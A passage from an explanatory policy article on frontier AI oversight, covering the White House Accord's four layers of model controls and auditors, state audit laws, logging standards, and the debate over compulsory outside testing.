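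OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it expects California's rules to diverge from the national and international standards still under development. Illinois partly addresses that concern by letting its agency designate a federal law or guidance document that developers may follow instead. The federal document must require equivalent independent audits and incident reports, and no federal rule of that kind exists yet.

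### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied mainly on cooperation. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on access to new models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the government can have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A rejected draft had allowed 90 days. The access period gives officials time to run tests, but it is not an independent audit.

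On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
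2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

The companies and the administration agreed the pledge's first deadlines on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting by the same date. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before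 the deadline for the standards they will audit against. The listed commitments do not include a date for the auditors to finish, a minimum level of access or a public report.

The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September, the auditor was to assess whether the controls work. According to the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". This may just be loose wording, but if auditors do the monitoring themselves, they will be poorly placed to judge how well the company monitors its models.

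Professional auditors have complained that the Accord has no rules for them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and an auditor writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless firms could undercut careful ones. Both work for companies that sell audits and might gain from rules that keep out cheaper rivals. Their concern is still sensible, because each developer chooses its own auditor and nobody has defined what a competent audit of a frontier model involves.

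### Formal standards

A law can require logs in general terms and leave the details to a standard. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires organisations to record event logs at least while an AI system is in use, and lets them decide which other stages to log. A company could therefore meet this control without logging any evaluations. ISO/IEC 24970, which deals only with AI system logging, reached the draft international standard stage in 2025. At that stage, national standards bodies vote and comment on the text. NIST's draft AI 800-2 is more useful for evaluations than either standard, but it is voluntary.

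The main instruments compare as follows:

| Instrument | Main duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Log use and document tests | Mainly national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Evaluate models and document the results | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 |
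| EU Code of Practice | Use outside evaluators, with exceptions | AI Office | None of its own | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Disclose the role of outside evaluators | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar disclosures | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Undergo a yearly independent audit | Auditor and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Audits from January 2028 |
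| White House Accord | Hire an external auditor | Board committee | None | By 31 December 2026 |

### Should outside testing be compulsory?

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against audits. A list of tests drawn up in 2024 would probably have included benchmarks that are now useless. The Illinois law doesn't prescribe any tests, and developers can update the frameworks that auditors check. Cooley (2026) sees that law as a move from making companies describe their safety processes to making them show that the processes work.

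Some developers want stricter rules. When OpenAI backed California's auditor laws, it also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start". Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would require outside testing and risk assessments, place evaluators inside the leading developers and let the government block dangerous training.

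David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had praised the companies in September for "accepting responsibility". Axios reports that he dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The objection has some force, because a fixed cost that Anthropic would hardly notice could cripple a small competitor. Legislators can reduce that problem with a revenue threshold like the one in Illinois, which exempts developers with $500 million or less. Whether Anthropic would benefit is also a separate question from whether compulsory tests would find dangers that voluntary ones miss.

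A shortage of evaluators may be the more immediate obstacle. The teams now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are small. A law that required similar work at every frontier developer would need either many more qualified evaluators or an exception, like the one in the EU's Code, for developers that can't find any.
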